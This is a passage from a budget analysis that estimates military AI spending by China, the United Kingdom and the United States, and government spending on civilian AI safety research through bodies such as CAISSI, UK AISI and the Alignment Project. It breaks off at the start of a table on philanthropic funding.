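The classified contracts are much harder to add. In the 2020 collection there were about 15 classified equipment awards for every 100 public ones. Suppose that ratio still holds and AI is as common among the classified awards. The total is then $0.43 billion if the average classified contract is the same size as the average public one, $0.94 billion if it is ten times as large, and $6 billion if it is a hundred times as large. A hundred times the public average is about $26 million, which is not a high price for a major military system. The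 ceiling on the Pentagon's Maven contract is about fifty times that. The estimate therefore varies fourteenfold with the average size of a classified contract, which outsiders do not know, and it leaves out projects too secret for any notice.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Public notices like these probably lean towards cheap purchases, because the PLA used them to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The study gives no spending total, and adding up the requests would not produce one, since some never lead to a contract. It also reports that the documents are no longer online, so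 other researchers cannot easily repeat or extend the count.

The notices are better evidence of the trend in spending than of the total. Between May and December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 AI-related award notices, 20% more than in the same months of 2023, and the value of those that listed a price rose by 12.5%. That is steady growth in small purchases, but a large classified programme could have started or ended in the same period without changing either number.

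### Investment funds and civilian firms

Some of the largest figures for Chinese AI come from government guidance funds, which resemble state-backed venture capital. A central or local authority puts in some money and seeks much more from companies and private investors, and the fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had announced more than a thousand such funds, with combined targets above $1.7 trillion.

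Acharya and Arnold estimated how much of this might go to AI. They identified 48 guidance funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technologies, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds overall had raised at most a third of their targets, which implied at most $209 billion for these 48. If the funds invested a fifth of that each year, which would be a fast pace, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. AI might then have received $2 billion to $8 billion, assuming generously that its share of this investment was about twice its share of the public research programmes. Acharya and Arnold suspected that the true amount was lower.

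Almost none of the money in these funds should count as defence AI spending, because the funds buy shares in commercial companies and no defence ministry controls them. Adding $8 billion from the funds to an estimate of military AI research would roughly quadruple its upper limit. The funds may still matter to the PLA, which can buy a product more cheaply if a local government has already helped pay for its development.

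The same problem arises with civilian companies. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages these companies and universities to supply the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts, and nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, though the biggest single winners were mostly established defence suppliers. When a civilian company sells the PLA a drone-control program it developed for civilian customers, the contract records the sale price but not the development cost.

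Some technology may reach military use without a military contract. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, reported that nearly 30 Chinese universities bought products from the robot maker Unitree over five years. At least five of the company's university customers were on US or Canadian export control lists for military-related activities. A university's robot purchase would appear in the accounts as education or research, and many such purchases are for those purposes. It would be wrong to count either all or none of Unitree's university sales as military.

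### What a yuan buys

All the dollar figures above convert yuan at market exchange rates, which understate what the money buys inside China. The usual correction uses purchasing power parity, the number of yuan needed in China to buy what one dollar buys in the United States. In a note, Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the yuan's purchasing power is more than four times the dollar's, but they appear to have misread the OECD's rate, which was a little over four yuan to the dollar. The market rate was about seven, so a dollar changed into yuan bought at most about 1.75 times as much in China as in the United States. The correction therefore raises $1.6 billion to no more than $2.8 billion, whereas multiplying by four would give $6.4 billion.

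Even a multiplier of 1.75 is probably too high for military AI. The general rate reflects rents, meals and haircuts as well as engineers' salaries, but AI systems also need chips, which sell at world prices. One PLA supplier of translation software built its products on Nvidia processors, and Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was still seeking advanced US-designed chips in 2023 and 2024. US export controls may make such chips more expensive in China than elsewhere. If half the money were spent on goods at world prices, the $1.6 billion would buy what $2.2 billion buys in the United States.

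### Close to the United States, or far below?

The main evidence that China spends about as much as the United States on military AI comes from Fedasiuk and colleagues. They compared an estimated $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion in Chinese spending with estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. CSET summarised the result as "roughly equivalent", and the South China Morning Post reported that China could be spending as much or even more.

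Their Chinese count includes autonomous vehicles, so the fair comparison is with both US categories combined, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The Chinese range is clearly lower, but its low end, $1.6 billion, is for equipment, while its high end, $2.7 billion, is Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for research. Adding equipment and research gives $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion, which overlaps with most of the US range. Rough parity around 2020 is possible, but only if the generous research estimate is right and the share of contracts matches the share of money, which it may not.

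Those who think China is far behind can point to the small contracts and the smaller defence budget. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also questions whether the PLA can make good use of what it buys. China still depends on foreign chips for advanced AI, the PLA may lack enough technically skilled staff, and its centralised command may limit the value of software that supports decisions. These arguments are more about results than spending. A military short of chips might spend less because it cannot get them, or more because smuggled chips cost more.

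Signed contracts allow the closest comparison, at least for 2024. The PLA's yearly rate of $376 million is a little over 60% of the roughly $600 million in Pentagon AI contracts that Stanford HAI counted for that year. A full purchasing-power correction would close the gap, although CSET's definition of AI is probably broader, which raises the Chinese figure by comparison. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, AI obligations across all US federal agencies have since risen to $7.2 billion, from $675 million in 2024. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* explains that the newer count covers contracts up to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. CSET's Chinese notices stop in December 2024, so they can't show whether the PLA's purchases rose similarly.

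## How much do the United Kingdom and other countries spend on military AI?

The United Kingdom plans to spend about £0.6 billion a year on military AI in the narrow scope, and about £2 billion a year in the broad scope, between April 2026 and March 2030. Programmes with AI in their name account for only about £75 million a year of that. The figures come from the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June.

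The table at the end of this section compares the UK with only the United States and China. It omits France, Germany, the EU's European Defence Fund, NATO's innovation bodies, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Ukraine. Their omission does not mean that they spend little on military AI or publish nothing about it.

### How firm the British plan is

The plan allots £297.7 billion to defence over the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. The yearly budget rises from £68.3 billion in 2026/27 to £79.1 billion in 2029/30. In US terms, the plan falls between a request and an appropriation, because the government has set the totals but Parliament still votes the money each year. The ministry calls its figures for individual programmes "indicative rather than precise cost estimates", and it may defer, shrink or cancel any programme.

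The budget also depends on £10.7 billion of savings that the ministry expects to make over the four years, and its plans for about £8.4 billion of that are still at an early stage. If all those plans failed, its contingency of about £5 billion would cover roughly three-fifths of the loss. New AI programmes with few signed contracts are probably easier to cut than submarines already under construction. The ministry has to report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027, so outsiders should be able to see which programmes have kept their funding.

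The published figures leave out capabilities the ministry considers highly sensitive and include few details on military intelligence. As with the United States, undisclosed AI spending could be large.

### The £300 million for named AI programmes

The plan's AI chapter covers four programmes. Taskforce RAID, short for Rapid AI Delivery, gets £100 million. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in sprints of six to nine months to automate military planning, direct swarms of drones, combine intelligence from many sources, and interpret radio and radar signals where an enemy is interfering with them. Project FRONTIER, which builds software to support decisions, also gets £100 million, partly to prepare the ministry for much more powerful AI. The Army gets £80 million for command software, and £20 million goes to analysing data from underwater surveillance.

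Together, the named sums come to a thousandth of planned defence spending. The Ministry of Defence expects its total AI investment to be much larger, because AI is also part of its bigger programmes. The ministry describes computing power as a critical limiting factor, but the AI chapter has no separate budget for it. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI computing, while all of Project FRONTIER would cost about $130 million.

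The £300 million is a minimum for several reasons. In *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to Parliament as defence secretary when the plan came out, Jarvis mentioned another £115 million for defences against "the threats of AI". The four programmes don't include this money, and he gave no breakdown of it. If it pays for software that resists AI-aided cyberattacks, it belongs in the narrow scope and raises the total to £415 million.

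Research is a larger omission, because the plan does not separate out AI's share of the £2.1 billion for core defence science or the £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation, the ministry's innovation agency. If a tenth of the core science money went on AI, that alone would add £210 million. The ministry has also given AI tools to at least 20,000 users across the department without publishing their price. The cost of staff chatbots is also missing from Pentagon totals.

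### What the targeting network costs

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of networks and software that would connect the sensors that detect a target, the commanders who decide what to do and the weapons that strike. *UK DIP 2026*, a report for the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan, 2026), gives two figures for the Digital Targeting Web, £1.8 billion and £740 million.

The plan gives two figures for the targeting web. The spending table for this part of the budget has £1.8 billion for the web and £5.5 billion for the Digital Backbone, the underlying networks and infrastructure. A list of the "most transformative investments" below the table has £740 million for the web and £420 million for the backbone. The smaller figures are selected investments within the larger ones, since £420 million can't be the whole cost of a £5.5 billion line. The full planned cost of the targeting web is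 therefore £1.8 billion, or £450 million a year.

Rozouvan describes the £1.8 billion as "additional", but the ministry does not. Some of it is probably older money, because in June 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* already referred to more than £1 billion for new battlefield technology, which sounds like the same project. The £740 million is more likely to be new, because the plan also gives two prices for the Army's surveillance drone project, CORVUS (£450 million in the table and £310 million in the list), and the ministry explicitly labels the smaller one as additional.

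Only part of the targeting web is AI. The £740 million covers image and map analysis, but also a secret cloud service and more reliable navigation and timing data. The £1.8 billion is therefore only an upper limit for the narrow scope. Including the Digital Backbone is harder to justify, because it mostly replaces fragmented networks that the forces would need even without AI. Counting it would more than triple the UK's narrow total.

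A smaller Army programme, Project ASGARD, does similar work on the ground. It connects drones, AI and weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and British troops in Estonia already use it. The plan includes £370 million for it over the four years. That money is in the land budget, which is separate from the targeting web's budget, so the two amounts can be added.

### The £5 billion for drones

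The largest British sum is "over £5bn" for autonomous systems, an average of at least £1.25 billion a year. Twelve of the items the Ministry of Defence lists have prices, which total about £4.8 billion. Three others have no price, including the AUKUS work with the United States and Australia on equipment for underwater drones.

The biggest items are naval. At least £1.3 billion goes to a "hybrid" fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.1 billion to autonomous mine hunting, a programme the UK runs jointly with France. The Army and other ground forces get £400 million for cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons, and the Royal Air Force gets £300 million to start developing uncrewed jets that would fly alongside its fighters. All of this is broad-scope spending. Some of it will buy fairly ordinary ships, since the hybrid fleet includes a new class of vessel that would control the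 uncrewed ones and apparently carry a crew.

Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), from a group that campaigns against armed drones, lists £5 billion for military drones and, separately, over £5 billion for military AI systems. The plan's AI chapter contains no figure close to £5 billion. The ministry calls the £5 billion "uncrewed systems" in one place and "autonomous systems" in another, so the group may have counted the same money twice.

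The ministry's breakdown of its spending on new technology supports that reading. It lists £3.6 billion for "AI and autonomy" over the four years and a little over £1 billion for "uncrewed systems". Together these come to £4.6 billion, which is close enough to £5 billion that they probably cover much the same programmes, so adding them to the £5 billion would probably count most of the money twice. The table doesn't define either category, so the figures can't be matched exactly.

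In this breakdown, spending on AI and autonomy would rise steeply, from £380 million in 2026/27 to £700 million the year after, then £1.2 billion and £1.3 billion, which a yearly average doesn't show. About 70% of the money comes in the last two years, and the next general election must be held by August 2029, during those two years. By then AI and autonomy would take about 6.5% of equipment spending, up from about 2% in 2026/27. CSET's estimate for China around 2020 was 1.9%.

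Much less information is available on money already spent. In *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2026) put spending on uncrewed systems at over £450 million, apparently within about a year. More than £300 million of that was for research and development. The plan's average of £1.25 billion would be nearly three times that total.

### How much of the money is new?

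The government has announced the drone money in stages, and each total includes the money announced before. In June 2025 the Ministry of Defence promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems, of which more than £2 billion was new. Pollard confirmed in January 2026 that an extra £2 billion had brought the total to about £4 billion. The June 2026 plan raised it to over £5 billion, so at most about £1 billion of that was new. Adding the June 2025 and June 2026 totals would give £9 billion, but would count the earlier money twice.

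Even the last £1 billion is uncertain. The 2025 promise covered the current Parliament, while the plan runs to March 2030, so part of the increase may reflect the longer period. Jarvis also told Parliament that he had moved a further £1 billion within the plan to suit modern warfare. If that money raised the drone budget, the increase did not add to total defence spending.

The plan did increase the wider defence budget, adding £15 billion to what the 2025 Spending Review had given the ministry. Jarvis said most of the extra would pay for training and for keeping ships and aircraft available. A ministry official told Janes (2026) that £11.6 billion of it was new cash. The other £3.4 billion was extra spending power, which the ministry gained by passing on the risk of costs such as security guarantees for Ukraine. According to UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to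 be funded*, the Treasury gives a slightly different account, which also includes savings inside the ministry and the sale or reorganisation of defence property.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, calculated in its *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* that cuts to other departments' investment budgets would cover about half of the new money, or £1.7 billion a year. Jarvis said the government had asked every department for 1% of its capital budget. That would include the department that funds UK AISI, though a cut of this size may not have reached the institute.

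The government initially had no funding source for £4.7 billion of the £15 billion, about a third, and left the gap to the autumn Budget (House of Lords Library, 2026). On 28 October the finance minister, John Healey, announced that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill it (Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). Healey had resigned as defence secretary in June because he could not support an earlier version of the plan.

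The same Budget may already have made the plan's totals too low. *Försvaret får mer pengar i brittisk budget* (Stenlund, 2026), an article in a Swedish business newspaper, reports that the Budget raised the target for defence spending to 3% of GDP by 2030. The plan had assumed 2.7%. If the ministry's own budget rises in proportion, it will get nearly £9 billion more in 2029/30, over four times the average yearly sum for military AI and drones. The June figures for AI do not account for the higher target.

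### The United Kingdom beside the United States and China

The next table sorts the British programmes by scope. Counter-drone equipment appears in it because the Pentagon's headline request also includes such equipment.

| UK programme | Four years from April 2026 | Yearly average | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four named AI programmes | £0.3 billion | £75 million | Narrow |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | £450 million | Narrow, as an upper limit |
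| Project ASGARD | £0.37 billion | £93 million | Narrow, as an upper limit |
| Drones and autonomous systems | Over £5 billion | £1.25 billion | Broad |
| Defence against drones | Over £0.75 billion | £190 million | Broad |
| **Total** | **About £8.2 billion** | **About £2.1 billion** | **Narrow items: about £2.5 billion** |

The plan's spending summary does not list the named AI programmes separately, so their £0.3 billion must come out of other budgets and could overlap slightly with spending on the targeting web.

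The UK is far behind the United States in cash terms, but it may not be as a share of its defence budget. The drones and the named AI programmes come to £5.3 billion, or 1.8% of planned British defence spending. The closest American equivalent is the FY2026 request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, about 1.5% of the $901 billion that Congress reportedly approved for defence that year. The FY2027 request would raise the American share to about 7%, or $102.5 billion of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon asked for, although some of the money would last for several years.

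The closing table converts pounds at about $1.32, the rate Rozouvan used.

| Country | Amount | Period | Scope | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2.5 billion ($3.3 billion) | Four years from April 2026 | Narrow | Fair. Official plan, with indicative figures and an uncertain AI share |
| United Kingdom | £8.2 billion ($10.9 billion) | Four years from April 2026 | Broad, including the narrow row | Fair. Official plan, with most of the growth in later years |
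| United States | $102.5 billion | FY2027 request, partly for several years | Broad, of which $53.4 billion narrow | Good as a record of the request, poor as a guide to spending |
| China | $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion | One year, around 2020 | Equipment and research, including autonomous vehicles | Low. Outside estimate, and the true figure could be well below it |

Adding the rows would give a meaningless total. The two British rows overlap, so a sum could include only one of them. With the broader British row and the top of the Chinese range, the sum is about $118 billion, and the American request makes up 87% of it. If the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's draft bill replaced the American request, the total would fall by more than four-fifths, even if the three countries' activities stayed the same. Using yearly averages would help with the British row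 but not with the American one, which has no published yearly schedule. The Chinese estimate is also about six years older than the other two.

Adding rows for more countries would cause another kind of double counting, because governments buy weapons together and give them to each other. The UK and France share the mine-hunting programme, so if a French total used the programme's full cost, the British share would appear twice. The UK also spends £3 billion a year on military support for Ukraine. A British drone sent to Kyiv could appear in both British spending and a Ukrainian total that included donated equipment.

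## How much do governments spend on civilian AI safety research?

The US and UK governments together spend somewhere between $90 million and $250 million a year on civilian AI safety research. The low figure counts only their two AI testing institutes, and nearly 90% of it is British spending. The high figure adds other AI work at the US standards agency, an announced increase for the British institute, and an assumed share of ordinary science grants. Other governments pay for safety research too, so the world total must be higher.

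### What Congress gave CAISSI in FY2026

The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry.

For FY2026, Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion. That included at least $55 million for AI, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, which quotes the joint statement that accompanied the bill. These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count CAISI's money three times. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited all three in an April 2026 letter to Congress (ARI 2026).

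The wording sets a minimum for NIST's AI funding as a whole and a maximum for the centre's. Two other sources give slightly higher figures. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal, puts the centre's starting point at $11.0 million, and the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), puts NIST's AI funding at $56.0 million.

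Only part of the $55 million pays for AI safety, even in the broad sense. NIST uses it for AI research and for "measurement science", which means developing reliable ways to test what AI systems can do and where they fail. Some of that work concerns serious harm, while some would help any company that wants its software to work properly. The $10 million is closer to what safety researchers would call AI safety funding, because CAISSI tests the most advanced commercial models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. CAISSI stopped publishing its research in 2026, so outsiders can no longer see much of what the money pays for.

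The $1.85 billion overstates even the funding for NIST's own work, because about $663 million of it went to projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, such as research buildings in their home states. A little under 5% of the remaining $1.18 billion went to AI.

### The FY2027 dispute over NIST

The Trump administration asked for $854 million for NIST in FY2027, 54% less than Congress had granted the year before. The table uses the figures Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026, in millions of dollars.

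| NIST budget | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes, including AI | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing research institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

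Two-thirds of the requested cut comes from dropping the members' projects. Excluding those projects, the cut is 28%, and more than half of that would come from closing the programme for small manufacturers. The laboratories, which do the AI work, would lose about 14%.

The request would raise NIST's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million, while cutting quantum technology by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. Nearly all of the AI increase would go to CAISSI. The House Science Committee says the centre's budget would reach $27 million, while NIST officials Gates and Szakal say $28 million. The difference is probably $0.9 million of routine adjustments, which the officials seem to have counted as growth in the centre. The money would also pay for 34 new staff positions.

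The new work would include about $11 million for evaluating the capabilities and vulnerabilities of American and foreign AI systems and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Under the broad definition used here, AI safety includes testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but not checking whether its answers reflect American values. Leaving out the whole $5 million would put the centre's requested safety budget at about $22 million.

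The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its bill for the Commerce Department and the science agencies (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $446 million more than the administration requested, but all of the extra money is for small manufacturers and members' projects. NIST's laboratories would get about $4 million less than requested.

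Senate appropriators released their version in November. Their summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and gives no separate amount for CAISSI. Neither bill had become law by 5 December, so NIST is running on the same stopgap funding as the Pentagon, and $10 million remains the best figure for CAISSI's current funding.

### Proposals for a larger centre

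CAISSI has no dedicated law defining its duties. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to create one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, twice the centre's current funding but less than the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027. Appropriators could grant more or less than that amount.

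The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the argument to hold up the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

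The House Science Committee adopted amendments that would give the centre more to do, according to its record of the session. They cover research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) and assessments of how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Both are central topics in AI safety and need scarce specialists and a lot of computing time. If the bill passed in this form and the centre were funded at the authorised level, it would have more duties and a budget about a quarter below the administration's request.

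Support for more money extends well beyond safety groups. Twenty-five other organisations, including a software industry association and two universities, signed ARI's letter asking Congress to raise funding for both NIST and the centre. OpenAI has asked for the same, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Neither the letter nor the report gives a target sum, so Obernolte's $100 million is the only specific proposal for a much larger budget, and he did not put it to a vote.

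### Safety research at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research at American universities, so it probably funds some AI safety work outside CAISSI. Its FY2027 request includes $655.2 million for all AI work, less than it planned to spend in FY2025. Most of that would presumably go to better algorithms, AI tools for scientists and other work not specifically related to serious harm.

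If only 1.5% of the $655 million went to safety research, that would equal CAISI's whole budget. At 5%, it would be about $33 million, or roughly three times as much. Finding the true share would mean sorting individual grants, which Konaev and colleagues found difficult with the Pentagon's research budget. One analyst might count a grant for making a medical model explain its diagnoses as AI safety, while another might count it as ordinary computer science.

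NSF's total budget probably affects university safety researchers more than any budget line labelled AI. The administration requested $3.96 billion for FY2027, compared with $8.75 billion in FY2026. NSF estimated that the requested budget would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Congress seems unlikely to agree to the cut. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, lists $7 billion for NSF in the House bill and about $8.83 billion in the Senate bill. It also describes growing concern in Congress that science agencies delay or fail to spend their appropriations, so even the enacted figure may overstate what laboratories receive.

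NSF also got $30 million in FY2026 for the pilot of a national AI research resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. Obernolte has promoted it partly as a way to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". The $30 million is better counted as general research support, because the resource could help university groups trying to make models faster as well as those studying how models deceive their users.

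### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British science ministry. The government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million out of £2 billion for a wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. Divided evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year.

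This is an average rather than an official yearly budget, and spending could well rise over the period. It agrees with a November 2026 Associated Press report that CAISSI's $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million at the October exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. The Associated Press may have calculated the same average, in which case its report is little additional evidence.

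DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Even at £200,000 each a year, including pensions and office space, 100 specialists would cost only a third of £60 million. The rest presumably pays for other staff, computing time and grants to outside researchers. One of those grant schemes, the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government opened in March 2025, supports work on preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. If such grants come out of the institute's budget, adding them to it would count the same money twice.

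HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it adds £40 million a year and brings the institute's annual budget to about £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million, so the increase is about 16 times CAISI's yearly budget. Obernolte's $100 million would have put the American centre ahead of UK AISI today, but behind it once the new money arrives.

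#### Other money under the heading of AI security

The institute's £120 million is less than a third of what HM Treasury listed as AI security in that announcement. The other £295 million is for a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a centre that will look for weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure (£70 million), and a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents in cyber defence (£60 million).

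Most of this money would fund the use of AI against dangers in general, rather than work on dangers that come from AI. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, would get £100 million to detect biological threats with AI. That could help against a pathogen designed with a chatbot, but it would help just as much against a natural outbreak. It resembles the protective masks in section one, and the case for counting it as AI safety funding is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits probably cost the companies less than their face value to provide.

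Two smaller British items are harder to classify. The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new ways of checking AI systems, mostly for a commercial market. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* reported £8 million of initial funding in 2024 for a laboratory whose partners include universities, a defence research agency and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The laboratory's subject fits the broad scope, but it is doubtful whether all of its money is civilian.

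#### Research and regulation

UK AISI's whole budget can reasonably count as research and testing because the institute does not regulate anyone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel companies to hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. The minister Baroness Lloyd was asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and she described it as committed to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). If Parliament gave it such functions, part of its budget would pay for inspectors and lawyers, and the whole budget could no longer be counted as research.

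### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is the clearest case of government money for AI safety in the narrow sense. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get advice from the institute's alignment team and computing time.

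The money is only partly public. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement from February 2026, lists all the backers below except Canada's AI safety institute, which the AI Security Institute names on the project's own page:

| Type of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, the research funder UKRI and the research agency ARIA |
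| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Charitable and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |
| Mixed | CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that also receives public money |

The announcement gives an amount for only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the total. Governments therefore paid less than about £21 million, since Microsoft and the charitable funds also contributed. Some of the backing may also have come as computing credits or as venture capital, which the project offers to researchers with a commercial idea.

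A total that included both UK AISI and the Alignment Project would probably count the institute's contribution twice, and counting the project again under Canada, Australia or OpenAI would make the double counting worse. The simplest remedy is to leave the project out of a total built from funders' budgets and use it only as evidence of what the money pays for.

The £27 million is also not a yearly sum. In February the government said a second round would open in summer 2026, but the institute says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who finished a one-year project from the first round could not count on applying to the same fund again.

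### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds risky research with potentially large benefits. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to find out whether mathematics could guarantee how an AI system will behave, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear. In the original design, people write a mathematical model of the AI's setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen there. The AI has to supply a proof that each of its plans meets this specification, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone carries out the plan.

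CAISSI and UK AISI mostly take a different approach, testing finished models for dangerous behaviour. Testing cannot show that a model will behave well in situations nobody tried, but a proof could if the proof's mathematical model matches the real world closely enough, which is the hardest part.

Safeguarded AI is one of many programmes at ARIA, so the agency's budget is a very loose upper limit on its cost. ARIA got £800 million for its first five years, and Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reported at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030. That is at least £250 million a year, four times UK AISI's present average, but much of it funds work unrelated to AI. The estimates at the end of this section exclude Safeguarded AI, so their UK portion is somewhat too low.

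In February 2026, the UK government announced that UKRI, the largest public funder of British research, would put £1.6 billion into AI over four years, or £400 million a year. Like most of NSF's AI funding, this is for general AI research. It is much larger than UK AISI's budget, and counting it as safety spending would wrongly multiply the British total by more than seven.

### Other governments

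Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to UK AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Canadian and Australian institutes back the Alignment Project, so at least some of these bodies pay for research abroad as well as at home.

Only some of the spending by other public AI bodies should be added to the British and American figures. The total should include bodies that test models or award grants, but only the research portion of a regulator's budget. The EU's AI Office, for example, helps enforce the AI Act, so its staff spend much of their time on compliance, and counting its entire budget would overstate European spending on safety research. National institutes that mainly coordinate other agencies or draft guidelines pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

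The estimates below cover only the United States and the United Kingdom. They leave out Canada, Australia, the EU AI Office, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and China. Their omission does not mean they spend nothing on AI safety or keep their budgets secret.

### A low and a high estimate

The table gives yearly amounts in millions of dollars, with pounds at $1.34.

| Source of money | Low | High | What the high figure assumes |
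|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISSI | 10 | 55 | All of NIST's FY2026 AI money is safety funding |
| UK AISI | 80 | 134 | The new £120 million covers three years |
| NSF grants | 0 | 33 | 5% of the AI money in the FY2027 request |
| UKRI grants | 0 | 27 | 5% of planned AI spending |
| **Total** | **90** | **249** | |

The low estimate uses only money that the two governments have already allotted to their institutes. It would rise to about $107 million if Congress granted CAISI the requested $27 million. The high estimate combines figures from different budget stages, since the NSF figure comes from a request and the increase for UK AISI comes from an announcement.

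The 5% share for NSF and UKRI is a guess. At 1%, the high total would fall to about $200 million, and at 10% it would rise to a little over $300 million. UK AISI remains the largest item at all three shares. The United Kingdom accounts for about 65% of the high estimate and almost 90% of the low one, although its economy is much smaller than that of the United States.

Worldwide, $90 million is a reasonable minimum, but the total could be higher than $249 million. If ten more governments each spent the $10 million that Congress gives CAISSI, the high figure would rise to about $350 million. A single government with a budget like UK AISI's would add nearly as much.

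## How much do philanthropists and companies spend on AI safety?

Philanthropic funders put roughly $400 million to $510 million into AI safety in 2025, and the total for 2026 will probably be between $1.0 billion and $1.7 billion. Even the low end of the 2025 range is well above the $90 million to $250 million a year that the US and UK governments spend. AI companies also give outside researchers grants and free computing worth roughly $65 million a year, most of it from one pledge by the chipmaker Nvidia. Their own safety teams probably cost more, but the companies publish too little to work out a total.

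### Funder by funder

The table gives the figures from Manifund's funder bulletin of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Manifund describes many of them as best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
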